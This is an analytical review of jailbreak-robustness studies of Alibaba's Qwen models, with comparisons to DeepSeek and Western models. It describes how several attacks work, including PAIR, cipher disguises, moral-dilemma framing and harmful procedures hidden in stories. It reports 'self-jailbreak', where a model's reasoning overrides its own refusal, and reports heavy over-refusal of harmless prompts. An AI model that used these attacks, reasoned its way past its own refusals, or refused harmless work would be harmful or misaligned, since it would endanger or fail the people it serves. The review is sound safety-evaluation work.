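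Without thinking, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 99.0% of the plain requests and 75.6% of the jailbreaks. With thinking, the figures were 97.3% and 52.0%. The jailbreak ASR about doubled, from 24.4% to 48.0%, while the result for plain requests hardly changed. The researchers found a similar difference on HarmBench, another published list, where the safe rate was 64.3% without thinking and 41.9% with it.

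Qwen3Guard, another Alibaba model, judged the answers in this test. A uniformly lenient or strict judge would not by itself produce a 24-point difference between two settings of the same model. But the judge may be more likely to flag answers written after reasoning because they may be longer or more detailed.

An operator can reduce the effect with a system prompt. Wang and colleagues added one that described the model as a safe assistant that should refuse harmful requests, and the safe rate under attack rose to 98.8% with thinking off and 90.8% with it on. A prompt that described safe answering as the model's task helped less, with rates of 93.1% and 77.4%. When the researchers added three examples of refusals after the first prompt, the safe rate with thinking on dropped from 90.8% to 77.6%. All of the jailbreaks were set in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the system prompt might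 do better.

*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) also found that models were easier to jailbreak in thinking mode, and its tests included the Qwen3 series.

### How reasoning can undo a refusal

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases it analysed, the model recognised the harm while reasoning, then overrode that judgment and answered anyway. The paper calls this "self-jailbreak". The test used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. One model judged whether the final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning had identified the risk.

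They also sorted these cases by how the reasoning went wrong. In about 59% of Qwen3-32B's cases, the model decided to answer with a warning, as if the warning made the answer safe. In about 37%, the reasoning reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance by supposing the user might be a student. The other 4% involved faulty logic, often because the prompt contained complicated or contradictory conditions.

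Wang and colleagues proposed a compatible explanation, that each step of reasoning is another point at which a jailbreak can steer the model towards complying. They did not examine the reasoning itself to test this. Mao and colleagues' results also do not prove that reasoning caused the failures, since the model might have answered some of the same prompts without it. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-8B with and without thinking is better evidence that reasoning causes failures.

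Mao and colleagues then retrained the models on corrected versions of their reasoning. Qwen3-32B's average ASR over five safety tests fell from 39.81% to 6.13%, while its average score on maths, science and coding tests fell only from 85.77 to 84.91. SafeKey, an existing safety-training method, lowered the ASR to 9.61% but reduced the maths, science and coding average to 75.00. The fall in ASR doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because a different method achieved most of it. But the result shows that a Qwen3 model can refuse far more reliably while keeping nearly all of its reasoning ability.

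### Where thinking helped

The clearest contrary result for Qwen comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) covers three Qwen3 models, each in a thinking and a non-thinking version. The team used 120 plain harmful requests and 96 jailbreaks, and ran most models through their developers' own APIs. These figures are success rates for the attacker, so lower is better:

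| Model | Plain requests, no thinking | Plain requests, thinking | Jailbreaks, no thinking | Jailbreaks, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 10.0% | 5.8% | 28.1% | 4.2% |

Only two of the six differences are clearly too large to be due to chance, and they point in opposite directions. On the first Qwen3-235B, thinking raised the number of successful plain requests from about 15 to 36 out of 120. On Qwen3-Next-80B, thinking lowered the number of successful jailbreaks from about 27 to 4 out of 96.

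The first Qwen3-235B is a single model with a switch for thinking mode, so the comparison isolates the effect of that setting. Each of the other two rows compares two separately released checkpoints, one trained to think and one not, so Qwen3-Next's thinking version may have done better because of its safety training rather than because it reasons before answering.

Some models from other companies also resisted attacks better with reasoning on. In Conley and Chang's study, reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47%. In the FlagEval tests, it cut the jailbreak rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75.0% to 33.3%, but raised the model's rate on plain requests from 18.3% to 32.5%.

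In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on 1,128 harmful requests graded by severity. They found that thinking increased the risk for the smallest model and the 235B but reduced it for the mid-sized ones. They attributed the 235B's result to a tendency to help even after recognising a risk.

Their result for the 235B model agrees with FlagEval's, but the improvement in mid-sized models conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B. The type of prompt may explain the conflict. Reasoning could help a mid-sized model recognise a plainly worded harmful request, but make it more likely to comply when a jailbreak supplies an excuse for answering. However, Qwen3-8B was slightly less safe with thinking even on plain requests, so the type of prompt explains the conflict only partly, if at all.

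## Are newer and larger Qwen models harder to jailbreak?

The tests of Qwen3 in conversations and in thinking mode covered only a few sizes. Two later projects tested the next generation, Qwen3.5, across a much wider range of sizes. Both found that models with at least 4 billion parameters resisted jailbreaks well and smaller ones did much worse. Two months later, one of the testers published far lower scores for several of the same models.

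### Eight sizes of Qwen3.5

F5 Labs is the research arm of F5, an American company that sells application security products. Every month it scores models from 0 to 100 on its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), where a higher score means a safer model.

F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) covers the May run, which included eight sizes of Qwen3.5. The 0.8B model scored 1.44 and the 2B model 1.28, but the 4B model scored 80.00. Above 4B, scores rose slowly, with one small dip, to 92.37 for the 397B model. The 27B, 122B and 397B models outscored most of the proprietary models in F5's tests.

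When F5 introduced CASI, it explained that the index considers how serious and how complex each attack is as well as whether it succeeds, while an attack success rate (ASR) counts all successful attacks equally. CASI also includes a "defensive breaking point", meaning the easiest route to a successful attack and the least computing power that route requires. F5's introduction gives no formula, so a score of 80 can't be read as a 20% ASR.

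A score near 1 is easier to interpret. F5 Labs reported that the two smallest models refused almost nothing in the test suite and failed nearly every red-team prompt. If so, a user would hardly need a jailbreak. The difference between scores of 1.44 and 1.28 is meaningless because both are at the bottom of the scale.

Models this small run on phones and in browsers, and some companies use them to sort requests before a larger model answers. F5 Labs warned that a small Qwen3.5 model used this way would let harmful requests through. A buyer who had seen only the 397B model's score might not expect this.

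### Three kinds of attack

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested more than 120 models at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Their score for jailbreak robustness averages the share of attacks that a model resisted in three sets:

- Jailbroken uses fixed tricks, such as role-play and manipulative instructions.
- Cipher disguises the request with a code or a substitution of letters.
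- PAIR uses a second language model as the attacker, which rewrites its prompt in response to the target's answers.

The five Qwen3.5 models from 4B to 122B averaged between 98.57% and 99.46%. The table shows three of them beside some other models.

| Model | Average | Jailbroken | Cipher | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.46% | 99.72% | 99.65% | 99.00% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 99.24% | 99.83% | 99.90% | 98.00% |
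| Qwen3.5-4B | 98.57% | 99.66% | 99.05% | 97.00% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.46% | 99.52% | 99.88% | 96.00% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.21% | 98.82% | 96.80% | 75.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.35% | 94.90% | 96.15% | 20.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.79% | 83.13% | 61.13% | 11.11% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 47.81% | 78.72% | 62.70% | 2.00% |

Deniz and colleagues claim that Qwen3.5 outperformed every API model. They labelled two of the API models "Claude-4.5" and "GPT-5", but the identifiers in their appendix show that they tested the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, so the claim doesn't extend to Anthropic's or OpenAI's largest models.

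Results vary far more on PAIR than on the other two sets. Of the 20 models in the full ranking, 16 resisted at least 94% of the Jailbroken attacks, while resistance to PAIR ranged from 0% to 99%. A developer can train a model to recognise a fixed trick once it is public. PAIR writes new prompts for each target and changes them after a refusal, so a model has to recognise the harmful request in any wording. Gemini 3 Flash resisted about 95% of the fixed tricks but only 20% of the PAIR attacks.

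The PAIR scores are nearly all whole percentages, which suggests the test used about 100 requests. If so, Qwen3.5-27B's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from three requests and could easily be chance, though its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is unlikely to be. The researchers ran the open models on their own machines and left the providers' filters on for the hosted ones, so Qwen3.5 seems to have earned its scores without a provider's filter.

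The limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per response could have inflated those scores. If a model in thinking mode reached the limit before starting its answer, the judge would probably have marked the unfinished response as safe. The same Qwen3.5 models gave acceptable answers to about 96% of plainly harmless requests, so the limit can't have cut off many ordinary responses, but the models may reason for longer about a jailbreak.

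Some of the resistance also comes from refusing too much. Deniz and colleagues measured this with OR-Bench, a published set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The five Qwen3.5 models handled only 37% to 43% of them acceptably, compared with 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Across all the models in the study, those more robust to jailbreaks tended to refuse more harmless requests, but the relationship was moderate (robustness had a correlation of −0.39 with the over-refusal score, where higher means fewer needless refusals). Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of the attacks without refusing as much as Qwen3.5 did.

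### Is the drop at small sizes general?

Deniz and colleagues also found that Qwen models with fewer than 4 billion parameters were less robust to jailbreaks. Qwen3.5-0.8B had a jailbreak robustness score of 54.5%, and the 2B model scored 62.8%, about 36 points below the 4B model. They suggested that a model needs roughly 4 billion parameters to learn complex safety behaviour, and that size matters much less above that.

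This threshold is based on an overall score that also covers skills such as factual accuracy and secure coding. The jailbreak results alone don't show the threshold in other model families. Meta's Llama 3 models became easier to jailbreak as they got larger, with robustness falling from 67.6% at 1B to 58.3% at 3B, 55.4% at 8B and 47.8% at 70B. Robustness in Google's Gemma 3 models stayed between 48% and 54% from 1B to 27B.

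The broadest evidence on small models comes from *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). They gave 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters the same 70 harmful questions, using 12 methods, including simply asking. A separate model trained to classify harmful text judged the answers. Model size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (+0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

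Their results for Qwen3, which include a 14B model as a larger comparison, show why an average can hide the effect of size. These are success rates for the attacker, so lower is safer:

| Model | Plain requests | PAIR | SimpleAdaptive | Average of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.7% | 78.6% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3% | 84.3% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 72.9% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
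| Qwen3-14B | 20.0% | 72.9% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

Larger Qwen3 models refused more of the plain requests. But SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate template with automatically chosen text, worked much better on the larger models than on the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the need to understand a complicated prompt before following it. Across the 59 models, those with better general knowledge tended to fail less often on plain requests but more often on SimpleAdaptive and multi-turn attacks.

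Results from a different kind of attack fit this explanation. The August report from F5 Labs (2026) describes Morality Dilemma, an attack that gives the model a misleading moral rule and asks it to judge an action by that rule alone. It succeeded 44.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 81.7% on Qwen3-235B-A22B and more than 86% on three leading Western models. The researchers behind the attack also pointed to the larger models' greater readiness to follow instructions. Because the attack aims to distort a moral judgment rather than extract dangerous information, its success rates are weak evidence of how the models handle harmful requests.

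Qwen3 had no sharp change in safety between 1.7B and 4B like the one in Qwen3.5, so size alone is an unlikely cause. Wang and colleagues found that training details mattered more. In most of the pairs they compared, models became less safe after an extra stage of training on users' preferred answers, perhaps because the preferences rewarded helpfulness without enough examples of good refusals. They also tested two 1.5B models that other researchers had trained on reasoning about safety, and found average ASRs of 6.7% and 1.6%. A model well below 4B can therefore learn to refuse, although those figures don't measure how often it would refuse harmless requests. Alibaba may have trained its two smallest Qwen3.5 models differently from the rest, but neither F5 Labs nor Deniz and colleagues tested that.

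The two projects also disagree about how unsafe the smallest models are. F5 Labs found no measurable safety behaviour in them. In aiXamine, the 2B model resisted more than half of the jailbreaks and scored 96.3% on a group of nine safety tests, many of which use plain harmful requests. CASI emphasises the easiest successful attack, which could explain a low score but not F5's observation that the models refused almost nothing.

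Differences in judging might explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues found that some small models responded to complicated jailbreaks with irrelevant answers, which a judge may count as safe. Even successful attacks on some of these models produced repetitive text with little usable detail.

### Lower scores in July

In an article on Chinese open-weight models, F5 Labs published July CASI scores for four of the eight Qwen3.5 models. All four scores were lower than in May. A dash in the table means the testers reported no score for that model.

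| Qwen3.5 model | CASI, May | CASI, July | aiXamine robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1.44 | – | 54.5% |
| 2B | 1.28 | – | 62.8% |
| 4B | 80.00 | 58 | 98.6% |
| 9B | 81.83 | – | 98.8% |
| 27B | 88.06 | 53 | 99.5% |
| 35B-A3B | 86.68 | – | 98.7% |
| 122B-A10B | 91.03 | 31 | 99.2% |
| 397B-A17B | 92.37 | 81.13 | – |

The 122B model lost 60 points, the 27B 35, the 4B 22 and the 397B 11. In July the 4B model scored higher than two much larger ones, so scores no longer rose with model size the way F5 Labs had reported in May. Published weights do not change by themselves, so the drops must come from how F5 tested the models or how someone ran them.

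Random variation looks too small to explain a 60-point drop. In the months up to May, the scores of six dated Claude releases each moved by less than 2.5 points, and MiniMax-M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax, stayed within a 6.5-point range. Scores in the middle of the scale may vary more than those near the top, which have little room to move, but F5 Labs recorded nothing close to a 60-point change for a stable model.

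The attacks did change, because F5 adds more than 10,000 prompts to its library each month and sometimes a new type of attack. In May it added BiasJailbreak, which repeats a harmful request while varying the demographic group it mentions. In July it added an attack that hides a harmful procedure in a short story and asks the model for a literary analysis. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) relays results from 26 models, in which this attack succeeded about 91% of the time on the Qwen family and 47.5% of the time on Anthropic's models. Adding it would therefore probably lower Qwen's scores more than Claude's.

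If CASI were a simple average of ten equally weighted types of attack, adding an eleventh that always worked would lower the 122B model's score from 91 to about 83 and the 397B model's from 92 to about 84. The 397B model's actual drop was close to that, but the 122B model's score fell to 31. CASI is not a simple average, and a reliable attack that takes little effort might lower a score much further by giving the model an easy breaking point. This would explain the July results only if the 397B model resisted the new attack much better than the 122B model did.

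Alternatively, the models may have run under different settings. A hosting company can serve an open model at lower numerical precision, add a system prompt or change whether the model reasons before it answers. Lower precision is unlikely to be the cause by itself, since Wang and colleagues found that it made Qwen2.5 models slightly harder to jailbreak. Thinking mode could matter more, because it doubled the jailbreak ASR of Qwen3-8B in an earlier test. F5 does not say in its reports where it ran the Qwen3.5 models or which settings it used.

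Jailbreak scores in general can be unstable because providers can change system prompts, classifiers and safety controls without renaming a model, according to F5's *The authority trap* (2026). That explanation makes sense for a closed model on its developer's servers, but it applies to Qwen3.5 only if F5 used a hosted copy. The same article gives the 4B model's CASI score as 80 in one paragraph and 58 in the next, without explaining the difference.

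The August results suggest that the test changed. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, went from 46.58 in July to 74.65 in August, and xAI's closed Grok 4.3 rose from 16.25 to 70.28. Claude Haiku 4.5, a date-stamped release whose scores had been steady, also rose by almost five points. Three companies' models probably did not all become safer in the same month, especially since GLM-5.2's weights are published. New scores for Qwen3.5 might have shown whether its July scores were a temporary dip, but F5 Labs' August report gives none.

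F5's records also conflict with its July claim that no open-weight model had ever scored as high as a new Nvidia model's 83.68. Four of the Qwen3.5 scores F5 published in May were higher. F5 may have overlooked those scores or rescored older results on a changed test. Either way, the May and July scores do not reliably measure change over time. F5 recommends using CASI to compare models and reading each score with its date and the exact model version.

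### High scores against attacking agents

F5 Labs publishes a second measure, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), which also runs from 0 to 100. F5 has autonomous AI agents attack a system built around the model. The agents try to extract private information or take control, and they adapt over many steps. The score combines how sophisticated an attacker must be, how long the defences last, and how much an attacker can learn about the defences from a failed attempt.

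Three of the models that did badly on CASI in July were in the ARS top ten that month. Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.04, the 122B model 89.81 and the 27B model 88.23. F5 Labs concluded that a model can withstand long, complex attacks and still be vulnerable to common jailbreaks.

Qwen3-32B had shown the opposite pattern in Cisco's tests, resisting most single-message attacks but failing against attacks spread over a conversation. The two results are compatible because the models belong to different generations and F5's agents pursue different goals from Cisco's attacker. But ARS doesn't show that Alibaba fixed the weakness Cisco found.

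Limited ability might also raise a model's ARS. The three models averaged between 16.0% and 29.3% on F5's capability tests, with the 4B scoring lowest, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 53.4%. An attacker who needs the model to carry out several steps correctly will get less from a weak one. Wang and colleagues similarly found that some small models lost track of multi-turn attacks. F5 has not tested this explanation for Qwen3.5, and it advises buyers to look at CASI, ARS and capability separately.

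### From Qwen1.5 to Qwen3.5

Wang and colleagues used the same questions and attacks on each generation, so their results can be compared. For the smallest models, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 39.7% on Qwen1.5-0.5B, 37.0% on Qwen2-0.5B, 40.5% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 45.2% on Qwen3-0.6B. The results for plain requests got clearly worse at the end of that series. Qwen2-0.5B complied with 7 of the 70 questions (10.0%), and Qwen3-0.6B complied with 25 (35.7%).

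The somewhat larger models improved slightly on average, from 44.2% on Qwen1.5-4B to 40.5% on Qwen3-4B, though the newer model complied with more of the plain requests. Wang and colleagues ran every model with its default template, so Qwen3's thinking mode may account for some of the difference. These tests give no sign that small Qwen models became safer with each release up to Qwen3.

The jump from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 looks much bigger. PAIR succeeded against Qwen3-4B 72.9% of the time in Wang and colleagues' study, but against Qwen3.5-4B only 3% of the time in aiXamine. The two projects used different questions and judges, and perhaps attackers of different strength. But aiXamine's version of PAIR succeeded against Llama 3.3-70B 98% of the time, so a weak attacker is not a good explanation for Qwen3.5's result. Even if the exact figures aren't comparable, this is the best evidence that a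 newer Qwen generation is harder to jailbreak.

An update within a Qwen generation can change jailbreak resistance as much as a new generation does. In the FlagEval tests, jailbreaks worked far less often on the 2507 checkpoint of Qwen3-235B than on the original, whether thinking was on or off.

Newer attacks may undo some of this progress. Among the 26 models in the Adversarial Tales study, the attack had its highest success rate, 94%, on Qwen3-Max, which is far larger than any model in Wang and colleagues' study. F5 Labs gave no separate rate for Qwen3.5. If that attack did cause much of the July drop in CASI, then Qwen3.5's improvement applies mainly to older kinds of jailbreak, including the three in aiXamine.

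None of these results covers Qwen3.8 or Qwen4. F5 Labs added 16 models in August, but none of the 13 it named is from Alibaba. The newest Qwen models in the aiXamine rankings are from the Qwen3.5 generation. Experiments that remove the refusals from Qwen3.8's open weights measure how easily someone can modify the model, not how well the original resists jailbreaks.

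## How does Qwen rank against DeepSeek and Western models?

Most tests so far have each focused on one Qwen release, but several Chinese organisations, including DeepSeek, have run the same attacks on models from many developers. In these comparisons, Qwen usually did better than DeepSeek's reasoning models and worse than Anthropic's Claude models, but its rank varied a lot with the topic and the version.

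### DeepSeek's own comparison

The supplement to DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, includes a safety report that compares R1 and DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen2.5-72B and three American models.

For the main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. The topics range from cybercrime and drugs to discrimination and family ethics, so the test covers more than harmful requests. A version of GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or a rejection, and its labels matched those of human graders on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then added jailbreaks chosen at random from a collection of 2,232 to the questions and ran the test again.

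| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

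Excluding the filtered versions, Qwen ranked third of six on both plain questions and jailbreaks. DeepSeek, naming its own models and Qwen, concluded that open models have more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones because a downloaded copy has no filter. That is true of R1, but the evidence for Qwen is weak, since its unsafe rate under attack was slightly lower than GPT-4o's and only 3.5 points higher than Claude's.

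The filter is the moderation layer on DeepSeek's own service, which checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends any match to DeepSeek-V3 to decide whether to withdraw the answer. With the filter on, R1 went from the least safe model in the test to one of the safest, although it then rejected 87.3% of the prompts. Qwen2.5's safety ranking against R1 in this test therefore depends on whether the user downloaded R1 or used it on DeepSeek's website.

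The report also covers six public safety benchmarks, four of them with scores from HELM, an independent evaluation platform. Qwen averaged 95.3%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%), o1 (93.6%) and GPT-4o (92.2%). Without the filter, V3 averaged 91.5% and R1 85.9%. Most of R1's deficit came from HarmBench, where it scored 35% and Qwen 83%. DeepSeek attributed this to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 tended to answer. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning from the grader, its HarmBench score rose to 58%, so some of the failures were only in the reasoning. R1's 85.9% in the jailbreak test may be inflated in the same way if the judge also read its reasoning there. Qwen2.5-72B has no thinking mode, so this doesn't affect its result.

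DeepSeek's test deserves some suspicion because DeepSeek competes with Qwen, but Qwen did better in it than both of DeepSeek's unfiltered models. DeepSeek had more reason to exaggerate how well its filter works than how badly R1 does without it.

### ForesightSafety Bench

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a much wider range of risks, including how models would behave as robots or in strategic games. Many of the researchers work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Four parts of the benchmark relate to harmful requests. In three of them, on general content, science and the environment, the researchers asked for harmful material plainly and then with up to five types of jailbreak. The fourth, on mass harm, used scenario questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, without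 jailbreaks.

The table gives each model's ASR, with its rank in brackets (1 is the safest). The jailbreak results cover 18 models for general content, 13 for science and 22 for the environment. The mass-harm results cover 22.

| Model | General content | Science | Environment | Mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.67% (11) | 20.94% (8) | 8.57% (10) | 77.78% (17) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8.80% (12) | 15.64% (6) | 16.61% (18) | 69.44% (14) |
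| Qwen3-Max | 11.07% (14) | 6.44% (3) | 0% (joint 1) | 5.56% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.60% (13) | 21.80% (9) | 10.36% (13) | 94.44% (22) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 45.33% (18) | 55.33% (13) | 58.75% (22) | 90.56% (21) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07% (1) | 1.64% (1) | 0% (joint 1) | 18.33% (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.07% (17) | 51.79% (11) | 27.32% (20) | 38.33% (5) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4.33% (9) | 52.61% (12) | 31.96% (21) | 61.11% (13) |

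On general content, all three Qwen models refused more than 99% of the plain requests. Under attack, they ranked in the lower half, close to DeepSeek-V3.2. The percentages imply about 1,500 attacks per model, of which 132 succeeded on Qwen3-235B, 144 on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 166 on Qwen3-Max. The difference between either Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. Speciale, a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, did far worse than any Qwen model in all three jailbreak tests.

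The Qwen models' safety ranking also varies by subject. Qwen2.5-72B, the oldest of the three, was the safest on general content, and Qwen3-Max was the least safe. On science, the order was reversed.

Qwen3-Max's best results call for some caution. It is available only as a hosted service, so a filter may have blocked some attacks. The data may also contain errors. Another of the paper's tables lists a violation rate of 0.11% for Qwen3-Max, while nearly all the other models have whole percentages from 2 to 100. The 0.11% looks like 11% entered as a fraction. A similar error could explain why Qwen3-Max's mass-harm rate is so much lower than those of the other two Qwen models, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

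The plain science questions don't help rank Qwen. All 13 models answered between 23% and 30% of them in a way the judge considered harmful, and most did so less often when the same subjects came with a jailbreak. On pharmacy questions, every model's rate was between 51% and 64%, even Claude Haiku 4.5's. Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can act as jailbreaks. It seems at least as likely that many of the questions had legitimate answers that the judge marked as harmful, and that adding a jailbreak made the models more likely to refuse.

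### TeleAI-Safety

Another large comparison, *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), was led by the AI institute of China Telecom, a state-owned phone company. It collected 342 harmful requests and tested 14 models, using 19 types of attack on the open models and 15 on the closed ones. Most of the other four attacks need access to a model's internals.

The Qwen models tested were small and fairly old. Qwen2.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 39%, the 11th lowest of 14 models, compared with 37% for Qwen1.5-7B and 50% for DeepSeek-R1. The Western models' averages included 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21% for o1, 28% for GPT-5, 31% for Llama-3.1-8B, 36% for GPT-4.1 and 42% for Grok-3.

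The four extra attacks make the open models look slightly worse. On the 15 attacks that every model faced, Qwen2.5-7B had an average ASR of about 37%, the same as GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues also found that some attacks triggered the closed models' moderation layers, which lowered their ASR, while Qwen had no such layer. They kept only requests that major models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 refused when asked plainly. Qwen may have answered some of those requests without any jailbreak, which would raise its ASR compared with the models used to choose them.

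Qwen2.5-7B had a lower attack success rate than DeepSeek-R1 on 11 of the 19 attacks and a higher one on eight. Fixed "Jailbroken" tricks worked 8% of the time on Qwen and 59% on R1, but the DRA attack worked 65% of the time on Qwen and 40% on R1. Success rates varied less across attacks on R1, from 38% to 72%, than on Qwen, from 2% to 73%. An attacker who could choose the most effective method for each model would have done about equally well against either.

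### Fifteen models without names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has probably tested more Qwen models together than anyone else outside Alibaba. In July 2025 it published tests of nine Qwen models, two DeepSeek models and four from Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, summarises the results and describes the tests as assessments of coding models. CAICT classed one of the 15 models as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

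CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Eleven models were medium or high risk, and DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them, so at least five of the nine Qwen models, and possibly all nine, were in those two classes. It is unclear whether either of the high-risk models was a Qwen model.

ChinAI relays another CAICT finding that doesn't name the model tested. Under attack, the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200%. The model could be R1, a Qwen3 model or something else, so the finding isn't evidence for or against Qwen.

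### What the US government tested

The starkest figures on Chinese and American models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, reports CAISI's comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

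CAISI didn't test Qwen, and DeepSeek's 94% is a poor guide to how Qwen would have done. Alibaba and DeepSeek train their models separately, and when DeepSeek ran the same jailbreaks on both companies' models, R1's unsafe rate was 85.9% and Qwen2.5-72B's was 29.7%. This result doesn't show that Qwen would have matched the American models' 8% in CAISI's test, which used different requests and attacks.

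The comparison also depends on how CAISI accessed the models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, it ran DeepSeek's weights locally rather than through the company's API. R1 would therefore have had no filter. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, so CAISI had to test them as hosted services, with whatever protections those services included.

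The DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models are open Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. Jailbreak results for these models don't show how Alibaba's originals or the full R1 would behave.

CAISI's later work shows that Chinese models differ in how robust their safeguards are. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) covers an open model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. In one test, CAISI gave each model 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. It seemed more robust than the other Chinese models in the safeguard tests, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. But it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, and it never refused practical tasks that involved developing software exploits.

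CAISI didn't include Qwen in these safeguard tests either. It again ran the Chinese models without added filters and left the American models' protections on, including specialised classifiers. That reflects how people would use them, but it means the tests compare complete American services with bare Chinese models.

### Where DeepSeek stands now

The American research nonprofit FAR.AI has published a more recent result for DeepSeek. Its *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request but complied with 98% to 100% of jailbreaks.

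FAR.AI also ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The ranking started on 29 July with four American models and did not include Qwen or DeepSeek. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of making xAI's Grok 4.5 fail in every field tested at $58. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Western models therefore vary too much to be treated as a single group when ranking Qwen, because an open Qwen model could be much easier to jailbreak than Claude and still harder than Grok.

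### The rankings together

The table lists the tests that compare Qwen with DeepSeek or with Western models. "Better" means Qwen was harder to attack or complied less often. A dash means the test has no such comparison or the published ranking doesn't settle it. The table omits CAICT's anonymous results and a test of Qwen-Max in English and Chinese, which belongs with the evidence on languages.

| Test | Qwen model | Against DeepSeek | Against Western models |
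|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, March 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B | slightly better than V3-0324 | better than GPT-4.1 mini |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | better than V3-0324 | slightly better than GPT-4.1, better than Llama 4 |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B | better than V3 and R1 without their filter, worse than both with it | worse than o1, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o under attack |
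| 0DIN, July to December 2025 | Qwen 2.5 and Qwen Max | both better than R1; Qwen 2.5 better than V3, Qwen Max worse | – |
| FlagEval, 2025 | three Qwen3 models | – | mostly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash under jailbreaks |
| Cisco, 2025 | Qwen3-32B | better than v3.1 on single messages, worse in conversations | in conversations, worse than Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma, slightly better than Llama and Mistral |
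| Chen and colleagues, December 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | better than R1 | worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-5, close to GPT-4.1 |
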